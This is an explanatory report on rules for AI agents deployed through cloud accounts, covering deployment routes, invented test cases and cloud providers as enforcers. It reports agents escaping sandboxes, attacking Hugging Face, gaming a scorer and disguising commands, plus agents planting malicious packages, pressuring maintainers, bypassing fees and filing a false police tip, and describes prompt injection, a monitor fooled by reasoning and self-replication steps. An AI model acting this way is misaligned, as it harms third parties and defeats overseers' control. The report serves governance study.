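# Rules and institutions for AI agents that anyone with a cloud account can deploy

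## AI agents, cloud accounts and the companies between them

An AI agent is a system that combines an AI model with a goal and a set of tools, and takes actions itself, step by step. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent keeps working until it finishes or something stops it. For example, an agent assigned to chase a firm's unpaid invoices opens the ledger, works out who owes what, writes the emails and reads the replies. It can work for hours or days without anyone watching.

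Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, that "anyone can deploy agents: the technological barrier to entry is low". They note that a company's staff usually have to clear a new agent with risk and compliance departments, while a private person running a free agent program such as OpenClaw approves it alone.

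Lawmakers who want rules for agents have to ask who is responsible for a running agent and who can switch it off. The answers depend largely on where the agent runs and which companies hold an account for the person who started it.

An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order does not change statutes or earlier regulations, and it gives SI the meaning that AI already has in law. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports guidance on misbehaving agents from two bodies with the new term in their names, a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and a Super Intelligence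 Security Center. Some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### How an agent runs

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into three parts. The model, which in nearly all current agents is a large language model, does the planning but can only produce output such as text. The harness is ordinary software around the model that turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. The scaffold is any further software that gives the model particular tools, a memory or access to outside services.

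In the invoice agent, the harness sends the model the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a request, such as to search the mailbox for an invoice number. The harness runs the search, using a password or access token that the owner supplied, and sends the result to the model, which writes the next request. Reid and colleagues treat this loop of planning, acting and observing as what makes a system an agent. Owners can add safeguards to the harness, such as a pause for human approval before any payment, but they can also leave them out.

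What an agent can do depends heavily on the credentials it holds. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, rents out computers, storage and networks over the internet. According to its documentation, customers can have an agent manage these resources through the AWS command-line tool. After one sign-in, the credentials can renew automatically every 15 minutes, keeping the session open for up to 12 hours. A command run from an organisation's management account can also create more accounts within that organisation, but not standalone ones. An agent with the right login can therefore rent more machines by itself.

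An agent's harness may run on a laptop or a rented server while its model runs in another company's data centre, and someone can stop the agent at either place. If the model is cut off, the harness has nothing to act on, unless its owner has set it to switch to a second model when the first fails. Shutting down the harness stops the requests to the model.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that "the agent" can refer to: the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions, tools and credentials), the process running on a particular machine, and the authority delegated to it by a person or organisation. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. A company that can identify the process on its machines may know nothing about the instructions or the delegated authority behind it.

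### Who can see an agent and who can cut it off

The developer is the company or group that trains the model. The deployer is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it its goal and access. How much control others have over the deployer's use of the model depends on whether it is hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and customers use it through an account or key that the provider can cut off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them outside its developer's control.

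The developer of a hosted model is often its host too, but other companies may also sell or host it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale, lists AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as sellers alongside Anthropic itself. Google Cloud offers some Claude models managed by Anthropic and others managed by Google. According to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, customers who use Claude through the AWS or Microsoft marketplace are billed in "Claude Consumption Units", at 100 units to the dollar. The company that has the customer's name and card on file may therefore not be the one whose machines process the agent's requests. Reid and colleagues also describe suppliers that sell finished agents as a service, which adds another company between the deployer and the host and means that the deployer needs no technical staff.

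Last comes the affected third party, a person or organisation that the agent's actions reach without having had any part in starting it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Model host (often the developer) | The agent's requests and the model's replies; the key and account behind them | The key or the account |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Nothing, once someone else runs the files | Nothing already downloaded |
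| Reseller | The customer's billing details and amount of use; the requests too, if it also hosts the model | Access bought through it |
| Cloud provider | The account, the payments, which machines are running, how much traffic they send and where; by default not the content of the work | The machines, their network connection, the account |
| Deployer | The goal, the tools, the credentials and any logs the harness keeps | The whole agent, while the deployer still has the logins |
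| Affected third party | An email, a login, a network address | Access to its own systems |

The companies in the middle can do less than the table suggests. A host that receives every request still has to notice the bad one among a very large number, and it can trace a request only to a key, which may not correspond to a single agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as having its own identity. If a host cuts off a shared key to stop one agent, it also stops the others using that key. Cloud providers can establish which process is running on which machine, but Otsuka and colleagues note that this does not guarantee what the process will do next.

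### Three routes to deployment

Most people will find a hosted model easiest. The deployer opens an account with the host or a reseller, receives a key (a long secret string) and pastes it into the harness. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. Text that the model has recently read and the host has stored costs $0.20 per million tokens. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps, reading 40,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each. It reads 20 million tokens and writes half a million in total, which costs $180 at the full rate. If 95% of what it reads is stored text, as it might be when an agent keeps rereading the same record, the bill falls to about $32.

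Customers can normally get an API key with an email address and a means of payment, but the large hosts ask some of them for more. OpenAI may require an original government identity document, and sometimes a selfie, before it gives access to certain products or models, according to its *API Organization Verification*. It may also ask businesses for registration papers and a tax number. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and customers who fail the check keep the access they already had. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks "for a few use cases", carried out by an outside firm, Persona. When Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow for identity documents, a spokesperson described the requests as a form of appeal for a small group of flagged accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID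 for some users* (2026).

The second route is to run an open-weight model on rented machines. The deployer rents a server with the specialised chips (GPUs) that large models need, copies the model's files onto it and installs a harness. This arrangement has no model host and no key that anyone could revoke. Runpod, which rents out GPUs by the second, says in its *Billing overview* that $10 is enough for a newcomer to try the service, though an account must hold enough credit to run the chosen machine for at least an hour. New accounts can spend up to $80 an hour by default, or $1,920 a day, and the limit rises automatically as the account builds up a history.

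Runpod's quick-start instructions for renting a first machine are to create an account, confirm an email address and choose what to rent. They also recommend two-factor login. Runpod accepts ordinary cards, prepaid cards (for which each deposit should be at least $100) and cryptocurrency. Its billing page mentions know-your-customer (identity) checks only for cryptocurrency payments, and then only where they are required.

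AWS, the biggest provider, asks for somewhat more. Its standard sign-up requires an email address, contact details, a valid payment method, a billing address and a phone number, to which AWS sends a code. Accounts based in India may face extra verification, but the listed steps don't require an identity document from anyone else. The account usually works within minutes. AWS is also testing a simpler sign-up with a limited number of customers, who log in with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon account, give a name and contact details, and confirm an email address. AWS may also ask for payment information, and if it does, it holds one dollar on the card for a few days to check for fraud. The features AWS lists only for the new sign-up include a script that connects the customer's own agent to the account.

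Smaller providers openly treat payment details as proof of identity. Vultr tells customers that a valid payment method "verifies your identity", and it accepts digital currencies and PayPal. DigitalOcean's *Why do I need to enter a payment method?* gives the same reason for asking for payment details. A successful payment shows that somebody can spend the money, which is mostly what a provider worried about spam and unpaid bills needs to know. It is much weaker evidence of who that person is, particularly if the money comes from a prepaid or stolen card.

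The remaining route is to run an open-weight model on one's own hardware. Small models run on a good gaming computer. The largest need several data-centre chips to run at a useful speed, and a server with these can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The main running cost is then electricity. No cloud provider can check the operator's account or switch off the machine. The agent still needs an internet connection, and to do much it usually needs an email account or a payment service. The operator therefore still depends on other companies, but they may not know that their customer is running an agent.

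### Four test cases

The four cases below are invented. They differ in who deploys the agent, what the companies know about that person, and which of the companies could stop the agent. A rule that works well in one case may do nothing in another.

In Case A, an agent goes beyond its task. A plumbing supplier with six employees uses an agent on a hosted model to chase late invoices, and gives it access to the firm's mailbox and ledger. When one customer disputes a bill, the agent finds a password for that customer's purchasing system in an old email, logs in and marks the invoice as approved, though nobody told it to. The supplier opened its accounts under its real name and means no harm. The model host processes every step as it happens, and the customer's system records a normal login.

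In case B the deployer is a criminal. He rents a GPU server under a false name, pays with a prepaid card and installs an open-weight model. He then sets up an agent that writes to pensioners, pretending to be their bank. The model's developer can't see any of this. The cloud provider can shut the server down if it finds out, but the name in its records is false, and he can then download the same model again and rent a server from another provider.

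In Case C, thieves use the stolen cloud login of an architects' practice to start an agent that searches other companies' systems for weaknesses. The provider's records are accurate, and even a strict identity check at sign-up would have passed the practice, because it exists and the card and phone number are its own. But the practice is not the deployer, because it did not start the agent, and it may not learn of the agent until the bill comes. Closing the account would stop the agent but also shut down everything else the practice keeps there.

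In Case D, the agent effectively no longer has a deployer. A freelance programmer sets up an agent on a rented server to look for mistakes on public web pages and email the owners about them. She then takes a full-time job and forgets about it. Two years later the agent is still sending emails, some of them wrong, from an address whose replies nobody reads. How long this continues depends largely on billing. Runpod stops a customer's machines when the balance reaches zero, which would end the agent within weeks or months. If she had turned on automatic payment, Runpod would charge her saved card whenever the balance ran low, and the agent would keep running for as long as the card worked. A monthly spending cap would not help much, since a cheap agent might never reach it.

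## Ways an agent in the cloud can cause harm

A rule that protected the pensioners in Case B would probably not protect the plumbing supplier's customer in Case A. The fraudster wanted the pensioners' money, but nobody wanted the supplier's agent to log in to another firm's purchasing system. To choose a rule, lawmakers need to know who, if anyone, wanted the harm and whether there is still someone who can be held responsible for the agent.

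In intended misuse, the deployer deliberately uses the agent to cause harm. In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of an agent that someone else started. An uninstructed action is one that neither the deployer nor an outsider asked for. No one remains responsible for an ownerless agent, even if it does exactly what its programmer told it to do, as in Case D.

| Kind of harm | Who wants the result | What a rule would have to achieve |
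|---|---|---|
| Intended misuse | The deployer | Find the deployer, deter him or refuse him service |
| Hijacking | An outsider | Make the agent harder to take over and limit what a hijacker gains |
| Uninstructed action | Nobody | Narrow the agent's access, notice when it strays, stop it quickly |
| Ownerless agent | Nobody any longer | Give the agent an end date, or let someone else stop it |

### Where the kinds meet

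Case C is intended misuse rather than a hijacking, because the thieves took over the architects' practice's account and used it to deploy the agent themselves. Better security at the practice would help, but making the agent harder to hijack would help only the thieves, since they control it.

An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that it reads. The model receives these as text, just as it receives its deployer's instructions, and may act on them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In July 2025, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined this kind of hijacking with two ordinary software flaws to take over OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user. The attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It would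 have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

Testers from the security firm Mandiant persuaded a company's internal coding assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and it copied confidential code to an account they controlled, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The assistant had permission to use the site that hosted the account, so it did not have to bypass any technical barrier.

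An agent can go wrong after reading something without having been hijacked. In Case A, the agent found a password in an old email that somebody had written for an innocent reason, so its login was an uninstructed action. It would have been a hijacking if the supplier's customer had hidden a line in an email telling the agent to approve the invoice. The login would look the same either way, so an investigator could tell the two apart only by seeing what the agent had read.

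Agents also pursue lawful goals by means their deployers had no right to use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. The model found a flaw in the university's server, ran commands there and completed its calculations. On another occasion, while an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work, the model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee.

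These are uninstructed actions as long as the deployer neither asked for the shortcut nor knew about it. If the deployer reads about it in the log and runs the agent again to get more free data, that is intended misuse. Telling the agent to get the data however it can falls between the two, and a court would have to ask what the deployer knew. The cloud provider usually can't tell what the deployer knew.

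The people an agent harms know even less about why it acted. In one real case, a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Anthropic recounts the case on its alignment research blog as a warning about how models behave. To the maintainer, though, the attack would have looked much the same if a deployer had ordered it, if an outsider had planted the idea, or if the deployer had stopped paying attention months before.

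The laboratory incidents of 2026 offer little direct evidence about ownerless agents, because in each case a company or institute could shut the agents down once it noticed them. They do show that an agent can leave behind accounts and access tokens that other agents can use. In tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, one agent posted instructions for reusing accounts it had left on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. OpenAI (2026) reports that an agent running on a different developer's model had also picked up one of the abandoned access tokens.

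### The Hugging Face intrusion

The largest incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have.

OpenAI reports that in May, agents in training runs found they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. Agents later took control of that server, and staff shut it down on 5 July. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Within two days, agents had found a new way to leave notes and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the public internet.

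There they found logins belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used these logins and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets. They also gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They used exposed customer logins at other companies as well, and attacked one of those services. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it peaked.

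*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and did not pay them. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents sent about 70,000 messages.

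Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company largely because they misunderstood how their exam was scored. The investigators found that within four hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to generate a valid answer to any exercise without solving it. They then wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. The most common reason in their logs for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the exam answers.

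Impossible or nearly impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the agents' behavior. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. The agents also had far more computing time than OpenAI's customers can buy. Some agents tried to cover their tracks, and in more than 7% of the transcripts an agent had disguised one command as another. Greenblatt describes the examples as easy-to-notice trials and reports that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

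An internal research prototype was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, for roughly 5%. The inquiry covered one week and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of how well they worked.

### The Anthropic and UK incidents

Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents across six of them. It found a fourth in August. According to its September assessment, a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, an outside firm had built a hacking exercise, the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

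Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used logins leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated companies' accounts but stopped when it concluded that the companies were real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on.

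AISI deliberately left its internet connection open so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs it found a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

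Most of the 19 belonged to one long effort by one agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to vouch for the code and pressed a real maintainer to approve it. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert human rather than on any technical barrier.

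In October Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents, many from tasks unrelated to hacking. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's web access. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

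The forms included US visa applications. A model under test submitted 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026, according to a State Department official cited in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the department processed none of them because all were incomplete.

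On 18 July, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. The department's spam filter caught the message. Search Engine Journal reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and was not trying to mislead anyone, but a detective who received the tip could not have known that.

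Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to a paid service in less than an hour. The bill came to about $50,000, and the loop disrupted business transactions that were under way. Help Net Security's account of the incident mentions no attacker. The US agencies' definition of a control incident requires a breach of limits that the operator set, so this case might fall outside it if the firm had set no spending limit.

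### The case for blaming configuration

Several security specialists think the word "rogue" attributes too much to the agents. In IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*, Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-verification company Trua, called incidents such as OpenAI's "purely governance and operational failure". In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security firm Sophos, McKerchar says the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about an attacker, and he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's first three cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one outside partner built all four of Anthropic's faulty tests. Its reporter takes this as a sign of a supplier problem rather than four separate model failures.

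The core of the argument is sound. Agents given a goal will try any available means of reaching it, and competent operators block any they don't want used. If operators did that reliably, the incidents would not happen, so rules should target operators. Anthropic accepts much of this. It believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

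In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

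Configuration alone also makes it hard to explain the UK tests. Some of AISI's instructions were faulty and led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but in other runs the agent went outside the challenge even though it had everything it needed to solve it properly. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes containment failures, where an agent defeats the barriers around it, from authority failures, where it uses access it already has for something nobody authorised. The Hugging Face case is a containment failure, while the UK case and Case A are authority failures. A stronger sandbox would not help in Case A because the agent needs the mailbox to do its job.

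The risk of harm depends on the model as well as the operator. In Anthropic's simulated replication of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about inferring from this simulation what the newer models would do on the real internet.

Better isolation would have prevented much of this, as the configuration argument holds, but that is little reassurance when anyone can deploy an agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and a government security institute all misjudged what their agents could reach, and a small business such as a plumbing supplier with six employees is unlikely to do better.

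These cases don't show how often agents cause harm when ordinary customers use them. Most of the serious ones come from hacking exercises, in which someone told the model to break into systems and switched off the filters that normally block such work. AISI's 10 runs in 122 came from one unusually hard challenge. Anthropic's four incidents in hundreds of millions of transcripts also give a poor estimate, because in most of them the model had no chance to attack anyone.

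Public products also carry protections that the tests lacked. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the separate checks in its coding product would have blocked two of them. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real. These protections come with a hosted model, but someone who runs an open-weight model on a rented server has to add them himself, which the criminal in Case B will not do.

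Anthropic considers the behaviour in its hacking incidents unlikely in ordinary use. That is plausible for break-ins, but less so for the October cases, because the tasks included jobs that people already give to agents, such as filling in forms and looking up public data.

### How well agents can break into networks

On 1 December AISI published results from its hardest test of whether a model can compromise a company network unaided. The simulated company, Zero Energy, had strong security controls, and the simulation's builders had not planted any vulnerabilities. Agents started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model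 had finished AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

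The test conditions favoured the agents. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, and some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the agents reach internal systems without the hacking that should have been required. Even so, AISI regards the results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and better tools or a human guide might improve them.

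An earlier test gives a better idea of where agents still fail. In September the testing company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of its individual exercises on attacking simulated networks. But the model scored 52% on exercises in evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and did not successfully attack a fully hardened target, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. This does not necessarily conflict with the December result, because Zero Energy gave the agents a head start and had no defenders for them to hide from. Evading detection looks like the skill that has improved least, which mainly benefits organisations that have someone monitoring their systems.

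Both Astra models are hosted, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects open-weight models may reach comparable ability in 2027. If they do, the thieves in Case C could run one on the architects' account with no filter and no model host to notice them.

### Accounts, money, computers and copies

An agent that could open accounts, pay for machines and copy itself onto them would be much harder to stop, since shutting down one server would leave the others running. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, 2025) breaks this ability into parts, with 86 tasks in 20 groups that cover obtaining resources, getting a model's files, copying an agent onto new machines, and keeping it running there.

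Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 of 20. Models could start machines at a cloud provider, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out model files that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat.

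Those models are now several generations old, and agents in the 2026 incidents took some of the same steps without anyone asking them to. They had the least trouble opening accounts. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and the first email provider it tried required a phone number. It tried to buy a number by using other people's payment credentials and by finding cryptocurrency, but failed. It then registered using a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. In the UK tests, agents opened accounts under invented identities, and GPT-5.6 Sol registered with two kinds of internet service provider.

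Agents also obtained computing power by using other people's logins. In May, two months before the main attack, an OpenAI agent used an exposed user login to set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service. In the PyPI case, the agent failed at the step that involved money but found a way to do without it. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model was pursuing anything beyond the exercise, so these were attempts to finish a task, not to survive. They also fell well short of the full series of steps that *RepliBench* describes, since an agent that can open a free email account may still be unable to keep a paid server running for months.

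Copying may be the easiest part for the agents this report mostly concerns. *RepliBench* counted stealing a model's files as one of its four areas, but an agent on a hosted model doesn't need the files, only its harness, its instructions, a working key and a second machine. An agent on an open-weight model can download the files from the same public page its deployer used. Someone still has to pay for the machines, and in Case C the architects do.

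## Cloud providers as the point where rules apply

AI agents often run on machines owned by a cloud provider, which has an account for whoever pays for the machines and can switch them off. Several proposals for AI rules therefore give cloud providers some of the enforcement work. Scholars of regulation use the term "regulatory intermediary" for a private firm that has to carry out part of a government rule by applying it to its own customers.

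*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud providers to airlines, which have to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to let some people board. Banks have similar duties under rules against money laundering, and some countries make telephone and internet companies keep records of what their customers do. Cloud providers already have a few duties of this kind, such as reporting child sexual abuse material. The arrangement appeals to governments because they can supervise a few companies instead of everyone who rents a machine.

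### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles: securer, record-keeper, verifier and enforcer. A securer protects the machines and whatever customers keep on them. For an agent, that includes the passwords and access tokens on its server, which a thief could use to pose as the agent's owner. A record-keeper stores information about customers and how they use the machines. Investigators who trace a fraudulent email to a network address can use these records to find which account was renting the address at the time.

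A verifier checks who the customer is, or whether the work on the machines matches what the customer declared. For example, a customer might say it is renting GPUs to model the weather, but the machines behave as if they are running a language model for an agent. An enforcer limits or refuses service. Heim and colleagues' examples include disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). This is the closest example on their list to a runaway agent.

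Heim and colleagues rate record-keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible for cloud providers, which already do both. They think providers could probably verify identities too, if they concentrated on their largest customers. But they consider it impossible at present to cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Without that access, a provider can stop the worm only by switching off whole machines or the whole account.

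### An argument built for training

The case for using cloud providers has four premises: advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, few companies supply it, a supplier can measure how much each customer uses, and it can refuse to supply more. If all four hold, a government can reach everyone who works on advanced AI by supervising a small number of companies.

The premises describe the training of large models well. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single calculations) would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Few companies can rent out that many. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate how many operations a customer has used. In an earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim point out that a government can't take back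 an exported chip, whereas a provider can suspend cloud access at any time.

Egan and Heim did not cover running models in that paper. The 2024 paper does, but only on a very large scale, and its definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to apply to a few big companies, not to individuals or small firms. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI agent trying to acquire more computing power so that it can copy itself, and they suggest that providers check that every customer is a real legal entity.

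An ordinary agent needs far less computing power than a training run. The agent described earlier reads 20 million tokens and writes half a million. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations for the whole job, roughly 24 million times fewer than the training run. If the model is hosted, those operations happen on the host's machines, and a cheap server or an old laptop can run the harness.

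Almost any hosting company can rent out a server that will run a harness, so a few companies don't control the supply either. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) advised the US government on cloud access. They set aside all cloud use that doesn't involve advanced AI chips, which they thought was probably most cloud use. This group includes the harnesses of agents that use hosted models. The supply of the strongest hosted models is concentrated, but that is a reason to regulate model hosts.

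Providers can accurately measure how much computing power an agent uses, but they can't infer much from it about the risk the agent poses. An agent that defrauds pensioners may use no more than one that chases unpaid invoices. Computing power is more informative in training, where it is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and so to the risk.

The power to refuse service carries over best from training runs to agents, since an agent's process stops when the provider switches off its server. But the deployer loses much less than a company cut off halfway through a training run, which may have spent tens of millions of dollars on it. The deployer can copy a folder to another provider and restart the agent the same afternoon. Refusal therefore works best against customers who have other things stored with the provider, and these are mostly legitimate businesses.

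### What billing and traffic reveal

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what data they collect and how easily customers could falsify it. The table applies their categories to agents.

| Information | What it can show about an agent | How easily a deployer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, card, device and login addresses | Who probably opened the account, and from where | Often easily |
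| Type and number of machines, hours of use | Whether the customer could be running a large open-weight model, and since when | Hardly at all |
| Power use, chip activity and network traffic | Whether the chips are busy, how much data leaves the machines and where it goes | With some effort, usually at a cost in speed |
| Code, files and messages | The agent's goal, its instructions, whom it contacts and whose passwords it uses | Providers don't normally look |

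Suppose a small server exchanges short encrypted messages with a model host every few seconds, day and night. It is probably running an agent or a chatbot, but the cloud provider can't tell which, or what job it is doing. Some harmful behaviour, however, shows up in traffic. A server that tries to connect to thousands of unrelated addresses is probably looking for machines with security weaknesses, and one that sends mail directly to thousands of people may well be sending spam. The provider can act on either pattern without knowing whether an AI model is involved.

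Automatic detection has been fairly accurate in the laboratory. One group of researchers trained software to tell AI workloads apart across ten model designs, using data from the chips, and it was right 95% of the time. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers in such studies mostly ran the workloads themselves, and that a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. If a provider had a million servers, 1,000 of them running harmful agents, a detector that classified 95% of each group correctly would flag 950 of the harmful servers and 49,950 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be right. Recognising a harmful agent is also harder than recognising a type of model, because the harm usually depends on what the agent writes and to whom.

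To learn that, a provider would have to read the content. Heim and colleagues consider direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable, and note that providers look at it only when they have permission, need to keep their systems working, or are legally compelled. In response to wider privacy worries, they argue that the rules would affect few companies and that data protection law protects companies less than people. This answer doesn't work for agents, since anyone can deploy one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern models while they are running, compares the monitoring of individual requests to communications surveillance rather than to financial reporting. Ansari considers it unresolved whether existing privacy law allows monitoring detailed enough to be useful.

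Confidential computing might reduce the conflict. It uses special hardware to let a customer prove one fact about a program without revealing the rest. A deployer could prove, for instance, that an agent runs on an unmodified model. Ansari thinks model hosts could offer this within two to three years if a regulator required it. It would help honest deployers show that they comply, but the criminal in Case B would have no reason to use it.

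### Two qualifications from 2026

In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) support cloud-level rules in principle but doubt that they are practical yet. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company also sells cloud services. They argue that current rules rely too heavily on testing a model before release, because deployers can make it more capable afterwards by giving it more computing time, better tools and scaffolds, or data that its developer never had. Somebody therefore has to watch what happens after release, and cloud providers are one candidate.

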